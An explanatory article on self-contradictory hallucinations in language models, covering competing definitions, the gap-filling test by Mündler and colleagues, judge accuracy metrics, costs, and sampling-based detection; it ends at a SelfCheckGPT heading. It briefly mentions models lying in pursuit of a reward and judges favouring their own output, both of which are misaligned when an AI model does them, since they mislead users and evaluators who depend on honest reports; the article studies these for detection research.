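# Self-contradictory hallucinations in large language models: evaluation, detection and mitigation

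## What hallucination and self-contradiction mean

A self-contradictory hallucination is a pair of statements by the same large language model, about the same subject, that cannot both be true. A large language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns in a huge body of writing; OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had ChatGPT describe the PlayStation 4, Sony's games console. One version of a sentence placed the machine in the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles. Another version, written for the same spot in the text, correctly placed it in the fourth. The PlayStation 4 belongs to the eighth generation of home consoles across all manufacturers, which is probably where the wrong number came from. A reader who knows nothing about the PlayStation can still tell that the model made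 a mistake, because the two sentences contradict each other.

That experiment used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which later models have surpassed, but the logic of the test does not depend on the model.

### Why one question can get several answers

A language model does not retrieve finished sentences from a store. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This drawing is called sampling. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole response y, made of T tokens, to an input x as a product:

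p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model can produce any response to which it assigns a probability above zero. Each sampled token also affects the probabilities of later ones, so once the model has written "1955" as a birth year, it continues as if 1955 were right.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In an invented example, the model gives 1955 a probability of 40 percent, 1960 one of 35 percent and 1957 one of 25 percent. At temperature 1 these probabilities don't change, and two independent draws disagree about two times in three. At 0.5 they become 46, 36 and 18 percent. At 0 the software takes the most likely token, so the answer is 1955 nearly every time, which is consistent but wrong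 if the true year is 1957.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Random draws explain only part of the self-contradiction. Mündler and colleagues varied the temperature at which ChatGPT wrote its descriptions over five values from 0 to 1, and kept it at 0 for the second sentence of each pair. Their detector flagged between 16.6 and 18.3 percent of sentences as self-contradictory, with no trend, and 17.4 percent at temperature 0. At that setting the model gives its likeliest answer both times, so something other than chance must have changed the probabilities. The obvious candidate is the wording, since the request for a second sentence differs from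 the request for a description. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found the same sensitivity in multiple-choice tests that involved no random draws, because the option with the highest probability was always taken as the model's answer. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, changing the form of the prompt altered the choice of several open models on more than half the questions, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

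### Competing definitions of hallucination

The word "hallucination" reached language technology through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning then changed. Researchers working on automatic summarisation applied it to any content that the summarised document does not support, even if the content is true. In both uses, the text is unfaithful to a given source. When people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, there was often no source to be faithful to, and "hallucination" came to mean fluent text that is wrong about the world.

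Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, use "hallucination" in this factual sense, to mean a plausible falsehood. The word "plausible" narrows the definition, so they count a misspelt greeting as an error but not as a hallucination.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to the factual sense. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treat truth as a separate matter, which they call factuality. In one of their examples, a user in late 2024 asks a model about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model, whose training data end in September 2023, names Tokyo. This is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another example, a model has a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars. When the user asks where the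 Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. This answer is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

They mainly argue that the two problems need different remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but teaches it no new facts, while giving it current documents corrects outdated knowledge. They add that a test of factuality needs a source outside the model to decide what is true, and people can dispute that source.

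Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data because hardly anyone outside a company can inspect the data used to train its commercial models. Their definition also exempts any output that some part of the training data supports, so a popular myth is not a hallucination if even one website in the data repeats it. This is hard to reconcile with users' interest in whether an output is true. Kalai and colleagues point out that the two senses of hallucination would coincide if the training data contained no errors, since the data would then support no false statements, but real training data do contain errors.

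The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are ambiguous because their meaning has changed. In the 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues that made them standard, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Bang and colleagues instead tie "intrinsic" to the input and "extrinsic" to the training data, and Agnimo and colleagues follow them. Kalai and colleagues extend "extrinsic" to include conflict with external reality. To illustrate an intrinsic error, they ask how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", a question whose answer is in the prompt itself; in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3. If a summary includes a correct fact that the article lacks, the addition is extrinsic under the 2023 definition, but Agnimo and colleagues count it as intrinsic because the supplied text does not support it.

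The term "confabulation" has both narrower and broader uses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that initializes sampling). In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are the same. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from its data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these have different causes and that using a single word for all of them is unhelpful.

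*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, uses "confabulation" to cover false content presented with confidence, output that diverges from the input, and output that contradicts earlier statements in the same context. It notes a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. The same complaint applies to "confabulation", which comes from the study of human memory. For this reason, Ganesh and colleagues replace "confabulation" with "randomness", though they keep the word "hallucination".

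The definitions part ways on quite ordinary outputs:

| Output | False about the world | Unfaithful to a given source | Ungrounded in the training data | Confabulation (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday that changes with each attempt | yes | no source given | yes | yes |
| A common myth, the same every time | yes | no source given | no | no |
| An answer that was right when the training data ended | yes | no source given | no | no |
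| A true detail that the summarised article lacks | no | yes | no | no |

Liu and colleagues try to unify these definitions in one formula. Every definition, they argue, assumes a reference world that fixes what is true and a policy for which source to follow when sources conflict. Given these, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who works on general question answering would not. The formula doesn't settle which of them is right, but it requires anyone who builds a test to state which world the answers have to match. Without that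 information, a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40 percent" means little.

Most work on self-contradiction needs only two senses of "hallucination". If the output should follow a source, a hallucination is plausible output that the source does not support. Otherwise, it is plausible output that is false.

### What counts as a self-contradiction

Mündler and colleagues define a self-contradiction as a pair of logically inconsistent sentences, x and x′, that the same model generates under the same context c, a prompt that fixes the subject. A contradiction between a model's output and an encyclopedia therefore does not qualify. The two sentences need not both appear in the answer a user reads. In the 2023 study, the researchers requested the second sentence separately to test the first.

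Work on contradictions within a single answer must be stricter about which claims the user is left with. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, counts a "hard contradiction" only when five conditions hold: the two claims concern the same object or quantity; they share the same conditions, time and measurement convention; they cannot both be true; the model has not withdrawn either or offered it as a mere alternative; and both still stand in the answer. In one of its examples, an answer counts six circles in an image and then lists three on the left and four on the right. Neither claim directly negates the other, so the reader has to add the last two numbers to find the conflict. *AbductionBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to chains of reasoning. It treats a step that openly corrects an earlier one as backtracking, and it does not count a step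 that only adds detail as a conflict.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) cites Aristotle's version of the underlying principle, that nothing can both have and lack the same attribute at the same time and in the same respect. If two statements are incompatible, at least one of them is false, but the contradiction does not show whether it is the first, the second or both.

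Both sentences in a contradiction are often false. For example, ChatGPT wrote in one sentence that William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at MIT, was born on 15 August 1955, and in another that he was born in 1960. According to his Wikipedia page, he was born in 1957. Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were non-factual in 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's self-contradictions. This figure may include claims that were merely unverifiable, because the annotators marked a sentence as non-factual whenever they found no support for it online, and 35.2 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned matters that online text could neither confirm nor refute. If all of these were counted as both false, only about 28 percent of the contradictions would contain two demonstrably false sentences. Even then, an editor who kept one sentence from every contradictory pair would often keep a false one.

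A self-contradiction also proves hallucination only in the factual sense of the word. Suppose the web pages in a model's training data give two different birth years for someone, and the model reproduces one and then the other. At least one year is false, but both have support in the data, so neither is a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' rule. Similarly, if a supplied document contradicts itself, two incompatible statements can both be faithful to it.

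Two statements that agree may both be false, and Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that a model can generate the same incorrect content consistently.

In logic and computer science, one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Freeman's birth year is 1957" entails "Freeman's birth year is in the 1950s". Two statements contradict each other if one entails that the other is false. If there is neither entailment nor contradiction, the relation is neutral, as between a statement about Freeman's birth year and one about his employer. Software for natural language inference sorts pairs of sentences into these three classes. Farquhar and colleagues also use entailment to compare answers, treating two as having the same meaning if each entails the other.

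### Hard cases

Many apparent contradictions disappear when the statements are dated. "The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo" was true in 2022, and the same sentence with Paris was true in 2025. Two different figures for a town's population may come from different censuses. Such sentences are consistent if they include their dates, but without dates both read as statements about the present, and a judge is right to flag them.

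Shared names cause a similar problem. One of the thirty subjects in the main test set of Mündler and colleagues is "John Holt (author)", with the word in brackets distinguishing him from a Jamaican singer of the same name. The author, an American who wrote about education, was born in 1923, and the singer was born in 1947. Two sentences giving those birth years are compatible if each is about a different man. In a description of the author they contradict each other, even if the model picked up the second year from a page about the singer, because the context makes both sentences about the author.

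A vague statement and a precise one usually don't contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, to which a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The date entails the year, but not the reverse. Their method requires entailment in both directions, so it treated the answers as different in meaning and wrongly signalled a confabulation. A test for contradiction should pass this pair, since both answers can be true, but flag "1 October 1998" paired with "1999".

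A judge that ignores hedges will also find conflicts that the text does not contain, since "probably 1957" and "possibly 1960" can be consistent. Liu and colleagues warn against this when they ask that claim extraction preserve the difference between "X is true" and "X is likely true".

Contradictions about fiction are harder to interpret. Homer Simpson is another of the thirty test subjects, and statements about him are true or false only within the series. The series has given him different ages in different seasons, so a model could contradict itself by stating two ages and still be faithful to an episode both times. Fictional worlds also leave some questions open. Liu and colleagues class a claim about the population of Freedonia, the invented country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, as unknown. Two different population figures would contradict each other, although neither alone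 is a hallucination under their formula. A contradiction about fiction is therefore a reason to check the source, but it is weaker evidence of hallucination than a contradiction about a real person.

A contradiction between opinions doesn't prove that either one is false. A model that calls a film a masterpiece and later calls it dull is inconsistent, but no fact makes either verdict false. A checking procedure for mental health chatbots in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) handles this by having a model extract factual statements, leave out opinions and subjective claims, and look for contradictions only among what remains. Reports of opinion should pass this filter, because "most critics praised the film" and "most critics panned the film" are factual claims about critics, and at least one is false.

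### How researchers score a detector

A judge that has to separate genuine contradictions from cases like these will raise some false alarms and miss some real contradictions. Precision is the share of flagged sentence pairs that are real contradictions, and recall is the share of real contradictions that are flagged. If the judge flags 25 pairs and 16 are real contradictions, its precision is 64 percent. If there were 20 real contradictions in total, its recall is 80 percent.

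F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 71 percent here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. When Mündler and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to judge ChatGPT's sentence pairs, it reached a precision of 90.0 percent but a recall of only 25.1 percent, meaning it missed about three in four contradictions. Its F1 was 39.3 percent, which is a fairer measure of its performance than the ordinary average of about 58 percent.

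Many detectors return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Agnimo and colleagues used this measure, among others, to compare 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four benchmarks. They found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, though the three models they tested were small and, by 2026, old.

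Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, while AUROC does not. For example, a detector might catch 80 percent of wrong answers and raise a false alarm on 10 percent of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 89 percent of its alarms are correct, which is its precision. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, the same detector's precision falls to 30 percent.

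## Testing a model with two sentences about the same fact

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), Mündler and colleagues describe a way to provoke self-contradictions. A language model, the generator, first writes a text. For each sentence in that text, the generator then writes a second sentence for the same place without seeing the original. A judge, which can be the same model or another, decides whether the two sentences contradict each other. A further stage uses the judge's verdicts to revise the text.

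The procedure uses only prompts and replies, so it works on commercial models whose internal probabilities outsiders cannot see. It also needs no encyclopedia or search engine. The group released it as a public tool called ChatProtect.

### Writing the second sentence

In its description of William T. Freeman, ChatGPT had written that he was born on 15 August 1955. A program called CompactIE reduces such a sentence to a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is Freeman, the relation is "was born" and the object is the date. The procedure then removes the object, which leaves a gap:

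(Freeman; was born; _)

The generator receives this incomplete triple and the part of the description before the tested sentence. It must continue the description with a sentence that fills the gap. ChatGPT filled it with 1960.

The preceding text identifies who the sentence is about, which matters because most sentences in a biography begin with "he" or "she", and a triple taken from such a sentence has a pronoun as its subject. The relation specifies which fact to supply. Because the prompt leaves out the object, the generator has to produce the date again instead of copying its earlier answer. If an earlier sentence in the description gave the date, though, the generator could copy it from there, and agreement between the two sentences would be weak evidence that the date is right.

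In a second example from the slides by Mündler and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote that Thomas Chapais, a Canadian historian, was born in Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec. Given the triple ("He"; "was born in"; _), it placed his birth in Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, a different town in the same province. The second answer is correct, whereas both dates in the Freeman example were wrong.

The Chapais triple also shows how the method can miss an error. "Was born in" can be followed by a place or a year. If the generator had given a year, the two sentences would have been compatible and the test would have missed the wrong town. The quality of the triples therefore limits what the judge can find, and a sentence with several facts needs several triples to test them all.

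### How much the prompt should reveal

If a prompt reveals too little, the generator can change the subject. The simplest prompt gives it the start of the description and asks it to continue. After an introduction to Freeman, it might write about his employer or his research, which cannot contradict a birth date. Mündler and colleagues found that this prompt triggered contradictions in 5.1 percent of ChatGPT's sentences.

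A prompt can also reveal too much. When asked to rephrase the original sentence, ChatGPT contradicted itself in only 0.2 percent of cases. A rephrasing prompt contains the date, so a model can do the task perfectly without knowing anything about Freeman. The low rate shows that ChatGPT could usually preserve a sentence's meaning, but it is very little evidence of whether the sentence was true.

Turning the fact into a question and having the model answer it worked better, triggering contradictions in 10.3 percent of sentences. The gap-filling prompt triggered them in 17.7 percent, even though a question such as "When was Freeman born?" also specifies the fact and leaves out the date. The gap-filling prompt may have triggered more because it has the model write within the description, at the point where it made the original claim, but the percentages alone cannot establish this.

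The 17.7 percent that later papers often quote is the rate at which ChatGPT contradicted itself under one particular prompt. The same model would look almost perfectly consistent under the rephrasing prompt. Another study's rate is comparable only if its researchers elicited contradictions in a similar way. A better prompt, or more than one attempt per gap, might raise the rate by exposing contradictions that a single second sentence missed.

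### Reaching a verdict

The judge receives the preceding text and the sentence pair, and must explain whether the two statements are contradictory before answering yes or no. For Freeman, it can point out that one sentence gives 1955 as the birth year and the other gives 1960, so they contradict each other. Comparing the two dates doesn't require knowing the correct year, and is much easier than recalling it.

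The order of the two steps matters because a language model generates text from left to right. When the explanation comes first, it is part of the context for the model's yes-or-no answer. An explanation generated after the answer could not affect it.

The judge can reach a correct verdict and still explain it incorrectly. For Chapais, it correctly noted that the two birthplaces differ, but added that both sentences agree about his law studies at Université Laval. The second sentence, as printed on the slides, does not mention his studies. The error did no harm here, but a reviser that relied on the explanation could have treated his studies as supported by both sentences.

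### How often four models contradicted themselves

Mündler and colleagues tested four generators: OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, and Vicuna-13B. The models wrote 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, an average of three per subject from each model. Two annotators labelled each sample.

To measure how far the annotators agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

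κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random but kept their usual proportion of yes and no. The correction matters when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 17.7 percent of sentence pairs are contradictory. Two annotators who applied that label at random at the same rate would still agree on 71 percent of pairs, mostly because both would usually say no. The study reports kappa values of 88.9 and 82.7 percent for its labels. At this rate of contradictions, a kappa of 88.9 percent means two annotators agree on about 97 percent of pairs.

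GPT-4 had the lowest rate, with contradictions in 15.7 percent of its sentences, and Vicuna-13B had the highest, with 22.9 percent. ChatGPT, at 17.7 percent, and Llama 2 fell between them. This order is expected given the models' general ability, but the range is surprisingly narrow. GPT-4 was far more capable than Vicuna-13B at most tasks, yet its rate was only about a third lower. The smaller differences are less certain, and the two percentage points between GPT-4 and ChatGPT might disappear with other subjects. The test used only thirty, and errors within one description tend to occur together because a model that knows little about a person will get several facts wrong.

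At ChatGPT's rate of 177 contradictions per 1,000 sentences, the 35.2 percent that online text could not settle would come to about 62. A fact-checker that searches the web would have to leave these undecided, but the contradiction still shows that at least one of the two sentences is false. Mündler and colleagues therefore present their test as a complement to retrieval.

The researchers also applied the test to short answers, using PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They found self-contradictions both with and without retrieval augmentation, in which a search supplies the model with documents before it answers. Some may remain with retrieval because a search for an obscure person can return a page about a namesake or a page that lacks the requested fact, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

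All four generators are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on models released in 2025 or 2026. A repeat would need newer generators, the same gap-filling prompt and new human labels. Without one, the claim that current models contradict themselves less often on this test is a guess, though a plausible one given their progress on other tasks. Later papers sometimes obscure how old the figure is and what it measures. For example, *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) cites the 17.7 percent as a rate of contradictions "within the same response", although the second sentence in the 2023 test was not part of the response.

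### How often the judge was right

When ChatGPT judged whether its own sentence pairs were contradictory, its precision was 84.2 percent and its recall 83.2 percent, for an F1 of 83.7. At these rates, if 1,000 sentences each yielded one pair and 177 pairs were contradictory, ChatGPT would detect about 147 of the contradictions, miss about 30, and wrongly flag about 28 consistent pairs.

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
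|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 147 | 30 | 177 |
| Other pairs | 28 | 795 | 823 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

The judge catches about 147 contradictions and raises about 28 false alarms. It flags 175 pairs in total, close to the true number of about 177, because the false alarms nearly cancel the 30 misses. A judge can therefore give a good estimate of how often a model contradicts itself while being wrong about 58 individual pairs. This makes it better suited to experiments that need only an overall rate, such as the comparison of ChatGPT's descriptions at different temperatures, than to checking whether a particular sentence is reliable.

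The judge evaluates a pair of sentences, but only the original sentence appears in the text. The annotators found both sentences non-factual in 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions. If the same share holds for the 147 contradictions that the judge detects, both sentences are non-factual in about 93 of them. In each of the other 54, the original sentence may be correct. Together with the 28 false alarms, this means that up to 82 of the 175 flagged sentences might contain no error. It therefore makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to check the sentence than as proof that it is false.

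The share of alarms that are wrong also depends on how often the generator contradicts itself. As the judge, ChatGPT wrongly flagged about 3.4 percent of the non-contradictory pairs. Suppose a better generator contradicted itself in only 20 of 1,000 sentences, and the judge kept the same recall and false alarm rate. The judge would catch 17 contradictions and raise 33 false alarms, so two in three alarms would be wrong. A judge that was good enough for the models of 2023 could therefore be of little use on a much more consistent model.

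ChatGPT was better than GPT-4 at detecting contradictions in GPT-4's sentence pairs, with an F1 score of 79.9 percent compared with 75.3 percent. GPT-4 had written both sentences in every pair, so it could not have favored its own text over another model's, a bias that several studies have found in models acting as judges. At most, it could have assumed that its own statements were consistent with each other.

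The evidence for such favouritism is also weaker than it first looked. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the question. They therefore compared each judge's votes for itself with its votes for another model in similar cases. Only 51 percent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant after this correction, although those examples accounted for 89.6 percent of the total measured self-preference. Some bias therefore probably exists, but hard questions can produce much the same pattern.

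GPT-4's pairs may have been harder to judge. ChatGPT also scored lower on them than on its own, 79.9 against 83.7 percent, as one would expect if a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. But this does not explain why GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT on the same pairs. The prompt may have suited ChatGPT better, or GPT-4 may have set a different threshold for what counts as a contradiction. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a similar result from CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark on which stronger models were better at criticising weaker ones, but weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones at criticising their own output. General ability is an unreliable guide to which model will judge best, so it is worth testing candidates on labelled pairs.

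Vicuna-13B, however, has a recall of only 25.1 percent on ChatGPT's pairs, so it would catch about 44 of the 177 contradictions in the example. It would raise about five false alarms, so nearly every sentence it flagged would deserve attention, but a sentence shouldn't be trusted just because it wasn't flagged.

Some of the disagreement between judges and annotators may come from the labels. In one doubtful pair from the 2023 study, one sentence attributes "conservative views" to a prince and the other attributes "liberal policies" to him. Unlike two different birth years, these descriptions could both be true. A prince can be conservative about religion and liberal about trade, pass reforms he privately dislikes, or change his mind during a long reign. The two sentences alone do not give enough information to tell whether they contradict each other.

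*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers evidence that cases like this one matter. It compared 13 language models with human coders on a range of text-labelling tasks. It held out one of three human coders at a time and checked how well each model agreed with that person when the other two agreed and when they didn't. The models and the humans disagreed mostly on texts that the humans also disagreed about, which suggests that ambiguous texts or instructions caused much of the disagreement, more than faults in a particular model did.

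These were not contradiction tasks, and in half of the studies the human coders agreed with each other far less than the 2023 annotators did. Still, two annotators with a kappa of 88.9 percent would disagree on about 30 pairs in every 1,000, while the judge in the example is wrong about 58. If the judge tends to be wrong about the kind of pair that annotators disagree on, doubtful labels could explain many of its errors. Counting how many of the 58 resemble the prince example would help check this.

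### Newer judges and better prompts

Nobody seems to have repeated the prevalence measurement, but Zhao and Zhang tested newer judges on 300 sentence pairs from the 2023 dataset, half of them contradictory. They compared several models and prompts. The table shows their F1 scores, and the numbers of pairs are calculated from their published F1 and accuracy.

| Judge | Prompt | Contradictions caught (of 150) | False alarms (of 150) | F1 |
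|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | direct question | 46 | 4 | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | step by step | 80 | 5 | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 prompt | 119 | 15 | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HalluClean | 131 | 20 | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | direct question | 53 | 1 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HalluClean | 94 | 3 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | direct question | 38 | 2 | 40.0% |

The choice of prompt affected the number of contradictions detected more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, detected 46 when asked directly and 119 with the prompt from 2023. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model trained to reason at length before it answers, detected only 38 when asked directly. HalluClean has the judge make a plan, carry it out and then give a verdict, which raised GPT-3.5's total to 131.

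Most of that improvement came from one instruction that Zhao and Zhang added to the direct question. It told GPT-3.5 that its task was to determine whether the information in two texts was contradictory, and it raised the model's F1 from 46.0 to 82.5 percent. The planning added less than five points more. The low scores of the two DeepSeek models are therefore probably a poor measure of their ability to recognise a contradiction. Both almost never raised a false alarm, which suggests that the direct question made them answer yes too rarely. The table does not show that judges have become worse since 2023.

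The table omits GPT-4o-mini because its published F1 of 84.2 percent and accuracy of 72.7 percent appear to come from the contradictory pairs alone. False alarms are impossible on those pairs, so the scores are not comparable with the other rows.

The equal split between contradictory and other pairs also inflates precision. With the 2023 prompt, GPT-3.5 raised a false alarm on one in ten of the pairs that were not contradictory. If the same rates held in ordinary text, where 177 of 1,000 pairs are contradictory, it would catch about 140 contradictions and raise about 82 false alarms, for a precision of 63 percent. That is well below the original study's 84.2 percent, even though the two F1 scores are almost identical. The 150 pairs are a small sample, and Zhao and Zhang's pairs may have been harder, but the gap is still a reason to check how common contradictions were in any test set.

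One pair the judges had to assess concerns the Bailey-Thompson House in Florida. According to one text, the Thompson family bought the house in 1959 and later donated it to a museum. According to the other, the family bought it in 1956 and kept it until 2003. The purchase years conflict, but the donation is compatible with ownership until 2003 if it took place that year. The HalluClean judge listed all of these details and correctly based its verdict on the purchase years alone.

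Other recent tests suggest that current models can be very good judges if the conflict is clear. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested whether a judge could recognise conflicts in evidence supplied to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reached F1 scores between 89.8 and 97.2 percent on five datasets. On the dataset with the lowest score, almost every conflict it reported was real, but it missed 18 percent of the conflicts. The judge compared statements in documents rather than two sentences from the same generator, so these results show what a current model can do on a similar task and cannot simply replace the 83.7 percent from 2023.

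Models that reason before answering seem to have an advantage when the contradiction is spread over several statements. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) used 380 sets of statements about positions on an invented map. The statements in each set conflicted only as a whole, so comparing any two of them could not reveal the contradiction. Each model could either infer the relation between two objects or point out that the statements were inconsistent. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini recognised 98.95 percent of the inconsistent sets, DeepSeek-R1 58.42 percent and GPT-4o only 15 percent. However, because every set was inconsistent, the test measures recall but not false alarms, and a model that reported an inconsistency every time would have scored 100 percent.

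Some recent results are weaker. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, compared its automatic rater with human labels on answers to questions about images. The rater's F1 was 86.3 percent on answers without a contradiction and 70.1 percent on answers with one. Reporting only the average, 78.2 percent, would hide the weaker result on the contradictions the rater is meant to find.

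Small natural language inference models need much less computing power than a large language model, but they tend to raise false alarms. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested one on self-contradictions in legal documents. The model found 81.6 percent of them, but its precision was 37.3 percent, so more than six in ten of its alarms were false. Combining its scores with a language model's verdicts raised F1 from about 51 to 89.5 percent. The researchers had planted the contradictions, and planted errors can be easier to recognise than those a model makes itself.

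*Privacy Washing* (2026) had the same problem when looking for privacy policies that promise one thing and describe another. Inference software flagged statements that were merely in tension, such as a general promise and a practice that applied to a different product. The study therefore gave the flagged statements to three language models from different companies and accepted a contradiction only if at least two agreed. The prompt included warnings about hedged wording, differences in scope, conditional exceptions and products that a promise did not cover.

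Those warnings would also help a judge of biographies, where "he taught at MIT" and "he taught at Stanford before 1990" can easily seem contradictory. The vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If all three misread hedged language in the same way, they will agree and be wrong. *Privacy Washing* acknowledges that high agreement between models is no substitute for human labels.

Even an excellent judge gives misleading results if the question it is asked is slightly wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together, one of them with the wrong destination in its instructions. When the agents could read all of each other's messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 28.9 to 55.4 percent, and the error seemed to have spread through the team.

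But the judge was told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, and it flagged agents that had only reported the error. Rodrigues gives the example of an agent noting that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona. Three judges from different companies then relabelled 1,832 outputs, separating what each agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. Counting only assertions, the difference between the two conditions shrank to −2.1 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Of the 50 teammate messages at the centre of the claim, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source. No human has yet validated these labels, and there were few scenarios, but the same problem can arise with sentence pairs. A sentence such as "some websites give 1955, but Freeman was born in 1957" mentions 1955 without asserting it. If the second sentence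 gives 1957, the two sentences are consistent, but a judge that only looks for clashing dates will still flag them.

### The cost of checking every sentence

The 2023 procedure uses many tokens because it repeats the text many times. Mündler and colleagues report that detection uses 79 times as many tokens as generating the description, and mitigation uses 90 times as many. For a 300-token description, that is about 24,000 tokens for detection and 27,000 for mitigation.

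Much of this comes from the context. To test the tenth sentence, the generator has to process the nine before it, and the judge has to process them again. For a description of ten equally long sentences, supplying the preceding text once for each sentence adds up to 45 sentences of input, or 4.5 times the whole description. The gap-filling prompt, the explanation and the conclusion each need that context, so the total is 13.5 times the description, not counting instructions, sentence pairs or explanations. For a text of twenty sentences, the same three steps need 28.5 times the description. The input therefore grows faster than the text, and a long report would take much more processing to check than a short biography.

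A program can test all the sentences at the same time, because no test depends on the result of another, so the delay need not grow as fast as the cost. Commercial providers also tend to charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and most of the tokens here are input. A cheap inference program could discard pairs that clearly agree before they reach the judge, as in the legal studies, but the generator would still have to write a second sentence for every fact. Testing fewer facts would save more, for instance only the names, dates and figures that a reader is likely to rely on.

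## Comparing many sampled answers

A test that compares only two sentences can miss a model's uncertainty if the model repeats its first answer by chance. Several other tests lower this risk by asking the model the same question many times and measuring how well the answers agree.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model assigns a high probability to "footballer", because its training data probably mention Messi's profession often. After "John Smith is a", no profession is clearly more probable than the others, so the model's answers vary between attempts. The model could also decline to finish the second sentence, but *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* notes that training tends to reward a fluent answer more than a well-judged refusal.

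Suppose someone asks a model ten times when William T. Freeman was born. Six answers give 1955, three give 1960 and one gives 1957, which is correct. (The counts are invented.) If the model keeps producing the years in these proportions, the probability that two independent answers disagree is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

Comparing two answers would therefore miss the disagreement 46 percent of the time. Five answers would all agree 8 percent of the time, and ten about 0.6 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra answers.

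### SelfCheckGPT

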